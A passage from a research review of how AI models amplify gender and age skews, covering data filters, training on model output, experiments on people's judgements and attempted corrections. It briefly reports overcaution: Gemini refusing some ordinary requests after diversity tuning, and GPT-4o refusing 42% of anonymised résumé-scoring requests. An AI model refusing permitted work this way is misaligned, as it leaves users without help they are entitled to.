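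This can happen even if nobody prefers one gender on purpose, because people may simply like answers that sound familiar. If the reward grows with the logarithm of an answer's earlier probability, the formula raises each probability to a power above 1, just as a low temperature does. If people prefer familiar answers strongly enough, the 60/40 split becomes 69/31 even at a temperature of 1.

This would fit the finding of van der Linden and colleagues that some chatbots gave every worker in a typical occupation the same gender. The researchers used the companies' default temperatures. Temperature alone would turn an 80/20 split into 99/1 only at a setting of about 0.3, so unless the defaults were that low, the models' probabilities had probably already become more lopsided before temperature was applied. But the researchers tested only finished models, so they couldn't tell whether preference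 training, another part of post-training or the wording of the request was responsible.

Their results for race suggest that narrowing isn't inevitable. On a scale from 0 to 2, racial and ethnic variety within occupations averaged 1.26 in Gemini's output, close to the workforce's 1.32. Van der Linden and colleagues again credit efforts to diversify that output. Even so, 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

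Preference training is a plausible cause of narrowing, but this audit does not isolate its effect on gender, and its main analyses leave out age. To test the effect directly, researchers could request thousands of profiles at a temperature of 1 from the same model immediately before and after preference training, then compare the spread of genders and ages. They could also do a second training run using pairs of answers whose rewards don't depend on the person's gender or age. If the variety survived only in the second run, the rewards would be the cause.

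### Data contributors and filters

Some of the skew is in the data before training starts. Women and men, or young and old people, may write and upload different amounts of material, and photographers choose whom to photograph. Zhao and colleagues used two collections from the web. In one, 65% of the activities appeared more often with men than with women, and in the other, 87% of the objects did. A model trained on these collections would learn to associate most of the activities and objects with men even if it didn't exaggerate the skew.

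A model learns from pictures of people, so the choice of pictures can create an age gap between a woman and a man of the same age. Suppose an actress and an actor are both 50, and the web has ten pictures of each. Eight of hers were taken at 25 and two at 50, while his are split evenly between those ages. Her average age in the pictures is 30, and his is 37.5. The age gap for the same celebrities differs between IMDb and Wikipedia, which offers some support for this explanation. The choice of pictures is the only cause in this section with direct evidence on age, though it explains a distortion in the data.

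Developers then filter what they collect to remove pornography, spam or badly written pages. A filter that makes more mistakes about one group will shift the balance. Suppose a collection has 40 pictures of women and 60 of men, and a nudity filter wrongly removes 20% of the women's pictures and 10% of the men's. That leaves 32 pictures of women and 54 of men, so women's share falls from 40% to 37%. Whether this is amplification depends on what counts as the training data. The whole process has made the skew worse than it was in everything the developer collected, but the model may have added nothing to the skew in the filtered pictures.

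Choosing sources also filters the training data. But GPT-2's reliance on Reddit can't fully explain the link between women and youth, because models trained on other sources show it too. Caption wording also matters, as Seshadri and colleagues showed for gender. Guilbeault and colleagues write that the causes of the association between age and gender are hard to identify from large observational data.

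An experiment on filters would be fairly simple. Researchers could run a filter on pictures or pages of known origin, compare how often it removes women and men of each age, and then train two copies of a small model, one on the full collection and one on what the filter keeps. Contributors are harder to study because researchers would need equal amounts of text on the same subjects by women and men of different ages.

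### Training on the output of other models

Developers collect training data from the web, which now includes the output of earlier models. This would change little if every model reproduced its data exactly, but when models exaggerate a skew, the effect can compound. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous one's output and writes at a temperature of 0.5. A 60/40 split would become 69/31 in the first round, 84/16 in the second, 96/4 in the third and more than 99/1 in the fourth.

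Adding human text to the training data slows this feedback loop. If half of each new training set is human text with the original 60/40 split, the majority's share levels off at 75% of the training data and 90% of the output. The skew can therefore keep growing or level off, depending on how much of the training data is human text.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) directly tested a loop in which a model's output becomes training data. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 biographies written by people and divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, and the researchers trained on those, repeating the process for five rounds.

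The researchers produced the new biographies in two ways. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, they gave the model three real examples and it wrote a whole biography. They also compared training the same model repeatedly with starting from a fresh copy each round. They kept training a control model on the human biographies alone.

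To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies that it had not trained on and had it choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. They then compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession *c*:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(\text{accuracy}_{c,\text{men}}-\text{accuracy}_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}$$

| Training text | Model in each round | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Final gap |
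|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Same model | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Real openings, continued by the model | Same model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Written wholly by the model | Same model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Real openings, continued by the model | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written wholly by the model | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

In the control, further training on human text didn't increase the gap, so the model-written text must be responsible for the rise in the other rows. The gap also grew after a single round, before the model's general abilities had declined much.

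The change varied by occupation. In the run with the highest gap, attorneys and nurses accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared differences. The model became much worse at recognising female attorneys than male ones, and much worse at recognising male nurses than female ones. The difference grew from 9 points to 43 for nurses but shrank for surgeons and rappers.

By the third row of the table, the model was failing more generally. Its score on a broad multiple-choice exam had fallen from 42% to about 25%, roughly what guessing would produce. Bias appears to decrease in that row, but a model that gets more answers wrong for everyone can have a smaller gap between men and women without being fairer.

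Other measures of bias only partly matched this result. In the run shown in the second row, one doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. Another, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence, rose from 58% to 61% after the first round but ended at 56%. Proskurina and colleagues give no margins of error, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. Developers also filter model-written text and mix it with human text, which this experiment did not do.

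*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) reports a more reassuring result from three rounds of instructions generated by Google's small Gemma-2-2b-it. Gender bias moved towards the same level wherever it started, though three rounds are too few to be confident that it would stay there. The two results needn't conflict, because bias in a loop can rise at first and then level off, as in the half-human example.

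Both experiments are about gender. To study age, researchers could use the same design with biographies that include a date of birth, chosen so that the men and women in each profession have the same ages. The model would write new biographies, including ages, over several rounds of training. One version would train only on human text, one only on model-written text and one on a mixture. If the women grew younger in the second version but not in the first, training on model-written text would have created an age gap that the original data did not contain.

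## Whether skewed images and recommendations change people's judgements

Several experiments have found that people's judgements shift towards a skew they have just seen in search results, generated pictures or a model's advice. Most tested gender or race. Guilbeault and colleagues also tested age, although their largest figure partly reflects what people already believed.

### Age estimates after an image search

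Guilbeault and colleagues ran the age experiment on 10 November 2023. They recruited 500 people through Prolific to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and 459 finished. Each participant worked through 22 occupations, drawn at random from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts. The session took about 35 minutes.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. People in the image group searched Google Images for an occupation from a list, uploaded a picture of their choice, stated the gender of the person in it and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. People in the control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the average age for an occupation from the same list. They also said whether men or women were more likely to do the job.

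People who uploaded a woman's picture estimated the occupation's average age as 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a man's. This difference doesn't measure the effect of seeing a woman instead of a man, because participants chose their own pictures. Suppose one person already thinks of dietitians as women of about 30, and another as men of about 45. Each picks a picture that fits and gives the age they already had in mind. Their estimates would differ by 15 years even though the pictures influenced neither of them.

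Comparisons with the control group give much smaller differences.

| Comparison | Difference in estimated age |
|---|---|
| People who uploaded a woman's picture, compared with those who uploaded a man's | 5.46 years lower |
| People who uploaded a woman's picture, compared with the control group | 1.75 years lower |
| People who uploaded a man's picture, compared with the control group | 0.64 years higher |
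| Within the control group, jobs that people linked with women, compared with jobs they linked with men | 2.15 years lower |
| Increase in the gap between women and men in the image group | 0.84 years |

The second and third rows imply a gap of 2.39 years between the two kinds of picture, less than half the 5.46 years in the first row. Guilbeault and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which may arise because the comparisons weight occupations or participants differently.

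The last two rows come from a regression that accounts for differences between occupations and between participants. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{age}_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + 2.15\,M_{ij} + 0.84\,M_{ij}I_i$$

Here *α* captures whether participant *i* tends to guess high or low, and *γ* does the same for occupation *j*. *I* is 1 for the image group and 0 for the control group. *M* is 1 if the participant uploaded a man's picture or, in the control group, thought men more likely to do the job. The gap is therefore 2.15 years in the control group, which saw no pictures of workers, and 2.99 years in the image group. The control group's gap is about 72% as large as the image group's.

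Even the 0.84 does not isolate the effect of the pictures. Random assignment made the two groups comparable overall, but the regression then sorts one group by the pictures they chose and the other by their beliefs. Someone who thinks most programmers are men might still upload a woman's picture because it came up first. A better test would give each participant a random picture, and could also vary how old the person in it looked.

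Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that image searches also strengthen age bias in hiring preferences, but the evidence for this is thinner. The more people associated an occupation with men, the older they thought a new hire should ideally be, with a correlation of 0.58. But only the control group answered that question, so the correlation shows an existing preference rather than an effect of seeing pictures of workers. The mix of jobs could also explain part of the result, since the occupations compared include fashion model and professional dancer as well as chief executive and professor. The image group rated how willing they were to hire the person in their picture, but the researchers use those ratings only to check their main findings.

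### Gender associations three days later

An earlier experiment, in the 2024 study of online images and gender, compares whole groups, so its main result avoids the problem of self-chosen pictures. On 5 March 2022, Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned participants to search for occupations on Google Images, occupations on Google News, or unrelated things. The analysis covers 423 people. After each of 22 occupations, participants rated which gender they associated with it, from −1 for women to 1 for men. The researchers then measured how far each rating was from zero, so a strong association with either gender counted.

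Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from zero than those in the text and control groups, which were almost identical. The distance from zero ranges from 0 to 1, so this average effect is small, but some occupations moved much more. "Model" scored −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. An earlier experiment found a shift of similar size. According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, Kay showed in 2015 that image search results could change people's perception of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%.

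The pictures participants uploaded showed a clear gender far more often than the news extracts did, which may explain much of the difference between the groups. Guilbeault and colleagues think pictures also have a stronger effect on their own. When they looked only at uploads that showed a gender, ratings were on average 0.41 away from zero after pictures and 0.35 after text. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of whole groups because it depends on what participants chose to upload.

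At the end of the session, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A person's score is positive if they sort faster when "male" shares a key with "science" and "female" shares one with "liberal arts" than when the pairs are swapped. The score is the difference in response times divided by a standard deviation of that person's times. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. The text group scored between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

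Participants repeated this test three days later, and only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. This doesn't establish a lasting difference between people who saw images and people who read text, although Neuroscience News' *Amplifying Stereotypes* describes it as one. The image group can differ significantly from the control group when the text group doesn't, without the two differing significantly from each other. Even in the first test, the difference between the image and text groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

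Guilbeault told Stanford University that the effect is "not a flash in the pan", but the published study calls the implicit results "suggestive", partly because the scores were less stable across the team's experiments than the direct ratings. Psychologists also disagree about how reliable the implicit test is. The follow-up did not repeat the direct ratings, so it can't show whether that 0.06 difference lasted, and neither test covered age.

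### Search pages with a fixed gender mix

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) controlled which pictures people saw. They first searched Google Images from 37 countries for "person" in the local language. The results contained more men in countries with greater gender inequality, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation was 0.50 when they repeated the searches from 52 countries.

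They then made mock search pages with gender mixes like those they had found. To limit the influence of existing beliefs, they used four occupations that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). In the first experiment, 130 people saw a page for each occupation. Some pages showed 90% men, as in Hungary and Turkey, and others showed equal numbers of men and women, as in Iceland and Finland. The researchers randomly varied which occupation had which mix.

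Before seeing the pages, participants mostly guessed that a worker in these jobs would be a man. Afterwards, they guessed a woman 58% of the time for occupations with a balanced page and 31% of the time for those with a mostly male one. The balanced pages caused nearly all of this difference, since the mostly male pages barely changed people's guesses.

Participants also chose between photographs of a man and a woman applying for each job. Judging from the reported statistics, they picked the woman about 64% of the time after seeing a balanced page and 39% after seeing a mostly male one. Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from a change in who people thought typically did the job. Everyone saw a page before choosing, so it isn't clear whether the mostly male pages reduced women's chances or the balanced ones raised them.

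Two further experiments compared pages showing 90% men with pages showing 70% women, a mix found in Belgium. In one, with 137 participants, each kind of page moved people's idea of the typical worker towards the gender it showed more often. In the other, with another 128 participants, people were also about 33 percentage points more likely to hire a woman after seeing the mostly female pages.

These effects are much larger than the 0.06 shift in the Google experiment, probably because the occupations were unfamiliar. Someone who knows nothing about perukers can reasonably treat a page of search results as evidence of who does that job. Most people have met nurses and teachers, so a page of pictures should change their minds less. The hiring choices are harder to defend, since an occupation's gender mix is no evidence about an individual applicant.

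The researchers took all these measurements in the same session, with no follow-up. They also asked for the likely age range of workers in each occupation, but the published results concern gender.

### Learning a model's bias

Repeated contact with a biased model could affect people more than a single page of pictures. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task with right answers. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

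A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and decided whether to change theirs. Over six blocks of trials, the share of "more sad" first answers rose from 51% to 61%. People gave these answers before seeing the classifier's for that set, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying individual answers.

Three more groups of 50 did the same task with different partners or different information about them.

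| Source of the answers | What participants believed the source was | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

The bias grew most when the answers came from an AI and people knew they did. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people may learn more from a model because its answers are more consistent and people assume it is better at the task. People also changed their answers more often when an AI disagreed with them (33% of the time) than when another person did (11%).

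In a separate experiment, 120 people estimated the direction of moving dots. An accurate algorithm improved their judgement, while a biased one made them more biased, and the two effects were about equally strong. Participants nevertheless thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, and people who don't notice a model's influence have little reason to correct for it.

In the experiment closest to ordinary use, which had 100 participants, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the people pictured, though men of all ethnicities hold only 44% of these jobs in the United States. Before and after seeing the pictures, participants repeatedly chose the most likely financial manager from six faces of similar age and attractiveness, showing a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). The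 pictures appeared in sets of three, with each set shown for 1.5 seconds. A control group saw abstract patterns instead.

The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% among people who saw the generated pictures and fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in the control group. The two changes differ by about seven percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13. Women's total share, summed from the reported figures, fell from about 46% to 42% among people who saw the generated pictures and rose slightly in the control group, though the researchers did not test that total. A second experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

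A model trained on the judgements of people it has influenced could learn a stronger skew, as models can when they train on one another's output. Glickman and Sharot tested only one pass from people to a model and back to people, and they say more research is needed to establish how long the effect lasts.

### Following a model's advice

Recruiters who use AI often see a recommendation for a particular applicant, which is more direct than a picture of a typical worker. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI systems that favoured certain racial groups. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when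 they had no AI or a neutral system.

Guey and colleagues note in their discussion of hiring that when recommendations were biased, people chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. That figure is the maximum, not the average. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants could follow the recommendation without rejecting someone clearly better. They might have resisted more otherwise. Wilson told HR Dive that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious.

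These results concern decisions people made with AI advice, so they don't show a lasting change in people's beliefs. Still, an employer can't assume that having a person make the final decision will remove a model's bias. Wilson and colleagues used only male candidates and tested only racial bias, so they did not test whether people would as readily follow recommendations that disadvantage women or older applicants.

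Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, did test gender, using a writing assistant. They asked 123 students at a university in Bangladesh to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. The researchers randomly assigned students to write alone, with a neutral assistant, or with one secretly instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs.

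| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who suggested a job matching the gender stereotype | 18 of 40 (45%) | 16 of 41 (39%) | 30 of 42 (71%) |
| Gap between men and women in language about ambition and achievement | 0.117 | 0.032 | 0.242 |

A classifier measured the share of sentences in each essay that described independence, goals or achievement. The gap in the second row is the average share for essays about men minus the average for essays about women. The biased assistant widened the gap by reducing this language in essays about women, while essays about men hardly changed. The assistant had shown the same pattern when it wrote essays by itself, with a gap of 0.343.

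The similarity suggests that students adopted much of what the assistant gave them, but it can't show whether they came to believe it, because each wrote a single essay in one session with the assistant's suggestions available. The instructions also made the assistant far more biased than an ordinary chatbot is likely to be, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about normal use.

### Long-term use and older women

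The longest follow-up in these experiments is three days, while people outside the laboratory see search results and generated pictures for years. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that the effects could accumulate. They could also fade between exposures, or the pictures may already have had most of their effect on people. In the age experiment, the control group linked women's jobs with younger workers even though its members hadn't searched for any occupation. Years of online pictures might have produced that 2.15-year gap, but so might films, conversations or experience at work, and a 35-minute experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

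Researchers could study ordinary use with a browser extension that changes the mix of ages in image results for a randomly chosen half of its users. They could compare the two groups' age estimates after several months, and again some time after switching the extension off. Participants would still meet real doctors and engineers, which might correct some of the skew.

Evidence about older women is even scarcer. None of these experiments tested whether a skewed picture or recommendation makes an employer less likely to hire an older woman than an equally qualified younger woman or older man. The Google experiment measured beliefs about the average age in an occupation, not judgements of individual applicants. A recruiter with a 58-year-old applicant's CV already knows roughly how old she is, so misjudging her age is less of a danger than seeing her as out of place in the job.

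eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports on research that found racial bias in an AI hiring tool across millions of applications. It also cites a survey in which the share of organisations using AI in human resources rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Records from real employers could help researchers measure the effect on older women if they included each applicant's age, gender and qualifications, the tool's recommendation and the recruiter's decision. Even then, a recruiter who agreed with the tool might have chosen the same applicant for the same strengths without it. Hiding the recommendation for a random sample of applicants would show how much it changes recruiters' decisions.

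## What has been tried to correct the skew, and with what result

Charities, developers and lawmakers have tried to correct the skew at every stage, from the supply of photographs to the use of finished models. Nearly all the corrections with a measured effect concern gender or race. The work on age consists mainly of picture libraries whose effect is unknown and a lawsuit that has not reached trial.

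### Picture libraries and image search

In 2019, AARP and the photo agency Getty Images launched the Disrupt Aging Collection, with more than 1,400 pictures of older people in everyday settings. The Centre for Ageing Better, a British charity, opened a free library with a similar aim in 2021. Both give picture editors an alternative to stock photos of older people who are frail or alone.

The timing fits some of AARP's figures, since negative portrayals of older people became much rarer between its 2018 and 2023 samples. But AARP did not compare brands that used the collection with brands that didn't. The pandemic also led many older people to spend more time on screens, which may explain why more of the later pictures showed them with computers and phones. The share of pictures showing them at work, which matters most for hiring, barely changed.

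Such a library is also too small to change a model's training data by itself. LAION-400M has 107.5 million pictures with people in them, so the library's 1,400 pictures would be about one in every 77,000 if they were all added. They could have a larger effect if thousands of websites used them, because every use puts another copy on the web.

A search engine can correct the skew by reordering the pictures it already has. Kay's 2015 study found that women were 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO", compared with 27% of US chief executives. Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, found that the results for an occupation by itself had come to match the workforce, but that the share of women fell again when they added "United States" to the search. They found the same weakness in four large search engines from different countries, which suggests that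 the improvement did not extend to the ranking of pictures in general.

Feng and Shah proposed moving some pictures of the under-represented gender up the page, which would make the results somewhat less relevant. They did not test age. To correct the age skew, a search engine would first need to estimate how old everyone in its pictures looks, and any errors in the classifier it used would affect the correction.

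### Balancing the training data

Balancing the training data by gender did not remove the skew from an image recognition model in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Tianlu Wang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers selected pictures so that each object appeared equally often with men and with women, then trained a model to label the objects. The model's labels still revealed more about the gender of the people in the pictures than the correct labels did, much as they had without balancing. The researchers had balanced only the labelled objects, and a model can also link gender with unlabelled things in a picture, such as clothes and rooms.

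Zhao and colleagues corrected the output of their image models without changing the training data. Their program chose the labels for a whole set of pictures together, under a rule that kept each gender's share close to its share in the training data. This cut amplification by 47.5% for objects and 40.5% for activities, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even complete success would have removed only the amplification, because the target was the training data's own skew.

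OpenAI used a similar method to correct a skew caused by its own filters. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), the company reported that removing violent and sexual pictures had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. It then gave more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had removed too often. In the earlier hypothetical example, the filter left 32 of 40 pictures of women and 54 of 60 pictures of men. Counting each remaining picture of a woman 1.25 times and each remaining picture of a man 1.11 times restores the original 40/60 split. OpenAI reported that its weights almost eliminated the difference between the two reductions.

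Researchers can add a copy of each sentence to the training text with the genders swapped, so that "the doctor finished his shift" is joined by "the doctor finished her shift". Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, on programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs had scored an average of 21.1 points higher on sentences that fit a gender stereotype than on sentences that broke one. Swapping, combined with corrected word embeddings, removed that gap in the researchers' test.

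Age has no equivalent of "his" and "her" for a program to swap. To turn a 30-year-old accountant in a text into a 60-year-old one, the program would have to change the dates, the length of the career and perhaps the children's ages, and the result would still have to make sense.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

The best-known early correction edits the embeddings themselves. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the embeddings of pairs such as "she" and "he", and combined the differences into a single gender direction, **g**. They then removed that direction from every word that should be neutral:

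$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **w** is the embedding of a word such as "nurse", and **g** has a length of 1. The term in brackets measures how far the word leans along the gender direction, and subtracting it reduces that lean to zero. To check the result, the researchers used the embeddings to complete analogies of the form "he is to *x* as she is to *y*". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotypes before the correction and 6% after it.

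Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the bias remained after the correction. They took the 500 words leaning most towards men and the 500 leaning most towards women in the original embeddings. A program given no gender labels then sorted the corrected versions of these words into two groups by similarity, and the groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of other words with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the correction.

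The correction moved each word away from "she" and "he" but not from its neighbours. "Nurse" no longer leaned female on the gender direction, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", which had also leaned female before the correction. A model that uses the embeddings can learn gender associations from these clusters almost as easily as from the gender direction.

The same problem would arise with the link between women and youth, because a test that uses the same direction as the correction is almost bound to show success. Guilbeault and colleagues measured the link by comparing each category's position on a gender scale with its position on an age scale. Removing the gender direction would erase the differences on the gender scale, so the correlation might vanish even if the vectors for "intern" and "secretary" stayed close together.

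Newer language models don't give each word one fixed embedding, so developers now rely mostly on post-training. In OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with typically female and typically male names. They rated about 0.1% of cases overall as showing a harmful stereotype, and about 1% for older models in some kinds of task. They found that reinforcement learning had reduced the problem, but they didn't test for age stereotypes. But post-training also seems to have strengthened some models' preference for women in hiring.

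### Diversity instructions in image generators

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to how DALL-E 2 handled prompts for a person, such as "firefighter", that gave no race or gender. The company did not retrain the model. Users soon found signs that the program was adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts. OpenAI reported that, after the change, people were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures showed people of diverse backgrounds. This figure measures how diverse the pictures seemed, not how closely they matched any real population.

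Suppose a generator draws women in a share *p* of its pictures of an occupation, and the program adds "female" to a randomly chosen share *f* of the prompts. If the generator always follows the added word, women's new share is

$$p' = f + (1-f)\,p$$

Setting *f* to 30% raises the share of women in an occupation's generated images from 10% to 37%, or from 90% to 93%. Using the same *f* for every occupation therefore overshoots women's actual share of the workforce in some jobs and makes the images more lopsided in others. Matching a benchmark population requires a separate value of *f* for each occupation, and sometimes adding words for men.

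Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures, but the tuning ignored context. In February 2024, users found that it drew people of several races when they asked for German soldiers from 1943, and women when they asked for popes. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people on 22 February. A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some ordinary requests. Google restored pictures of people about six months later with a newer generator.

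*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that instructing OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to show diverse people increased the number of genders and races in pictures of historical events, but made the pictures less accurate about who took part. The researchers reduced the errors by having a language model first recall who was there and adding those facts to the prompt. This method relies on a historical record, so it doesn't settle what mix of people to show for "an engineer", where the right answer depends on which benchmark is used.

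Adding women to pictures can also make the shortage of older people worse. Suppose that in a generator's pictures of workers, the men look 40 on average and the women look 34, a gap within the range that Chakraborty and colleagues measured. Raising women's share from 10% to 50% would lower the workers' average apparent age from 39.4 to 37, and the women would still look six years younger than the men.

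Shen, Du and colleagues (2024) corrected age and gender together in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. Their program generated a batch of faces with Stable Diffusion, used classifiers to label them, and worked out which faces had to change for the batch to reach a target mix. It then trained Stable Diffusion towards that mix. The method greatly reduced gender and racial bias in pictures of occupations. In a further test, the researchers set the share of older faces at 25% while balancing gender and race.

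Among the corrections in this field's main experiments on pictures, embeddings and hiring, the one with a target of 25% older people is the clearest test of age and gender together. But that target doesn't by itself remove the link between women and youth. A batch with equal numbers of men and women would still meet it if half the men and none of the women looked older. The target has to apply within each gender, and a test should report the age gap between women and men as well as the overall share of older faces.

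### Asking a model to be fair

For an employer who uses someone else's model, the easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. The PNAS study from Bocconi tested two such instructions. Asking the models for gender neutrality had almost no effect on the bias, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the original penalty of about 2.7% in male-dominated jobs. According to Antipov, the second instruction raised women's scores regardless of occupation, including in jobs where they already had an advantage.

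Carlos Carrasco Farré told SMC España that, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions like these to correct bias. Giving the models more detail about an applicant's education and experience worked better for writing résumés, making those for women and men more alike, but the bias in scoring remained.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested a more forceful instruction in Japanese. The researchers converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each from 1 to 10 for two jobs, under 12 female and 12 male names. Résumés scored 0.162 points higher on average under female names. The researchers then told the models to ignore the name completely, not to infer gender from it, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The table gives women's advantage in four of the models, in standard deviations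 of the difference between paired scores.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.125 |

Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction made no meaningful difference. The results in the table are slightly more favorable, since the advantage fell by between a fifth and a half in three models. But it rose in Llama, and the margins of error before and after the instruction overlap in all four models.

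Older models responded no better. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested two prompts meant to reduce bias. One said that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion and expected fair, unbiased evaluation, and the other asked the model to give reasons. Neither consistently reduced bias, and two of the study's most striking results came from these prompts. The model that was up to three times as likely to hire women had received one of them, and the offer of 89 cents to a woman for each dollar to a man followed the statement about fairness. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

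Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that asking for an explanation may amplify bias in résumé screening.

Some earlier experiments found that a simple instruction against bias worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, offer a reason for the conflicting results. Such instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With those details, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring women over men and Black candidates over White ones. A company that tests its instruction on a short, artificial prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that it works.

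Employers can also reword the job advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 40 advertisements, some with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and others with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small models then rated how well each job suited a candidate described as male or female. The first kind of wording lowered women's ratings, and the second partly reversed the penalty. However, the job titles changed along with the wording, for example from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so stereotypes about who does which job could explain much of the effect. In a further test, the researchers traced the bias mainly to the label stating the candidate's gender, which suggests that removing the label would help more than rewording the advertisement.

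### Anonymising applications

Removing the name and gender almost eliminated women's advantage in a paired audit by Hoffstedde and colleagues, who used a filter to replace every name with a placeholder. This result is partly due to the audit's design. The paired résumés differed only in the name, so without it the models were scoring the same document twice. Real applications from women and men differ in other ways, and the filter does not remove those differences. GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

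In the PNAS study, a classifier could still identify the intended gender of an anonymised résumé 81% of the time. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found much the same in German. They combined 30 real job-seekers' profiles with 40 names and had each model write 1,200 résumés. They then deleted the personal details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, such as "Berater" for "Beraterin" (a female consultant).

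A simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared still identified the gender of the name in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of those by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method could barely distinguish German names from Turkish ones, with accuracies of 50% to 52%.

The main clue was the choice of word for "specialist". All three models wrote the neutral "Fachkraft" more often for women. For men, ChatGPT preferred "Fachmann", which the researchers had merged with its female form, and Gemini preferred "Profi". A program could replace all of these with one word, which might remove much of this signal, but finding every such habit in every language and model would be harder. Leininger and colleagues suggest a simpler option for applicants, which is to leave out their name when they ask a model to write the résumé,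 so that the model can't guess their gender from it.

A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but doesn't establish that a hiring model uses it. Tan and colleagues provide evidence that models can. They made 4,000 versions of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore, adding details typical of different ethnic groups and of women or men. The models inferred the applicants' gender from hobbies and activities, and favoured details associated with Chinese and White men.

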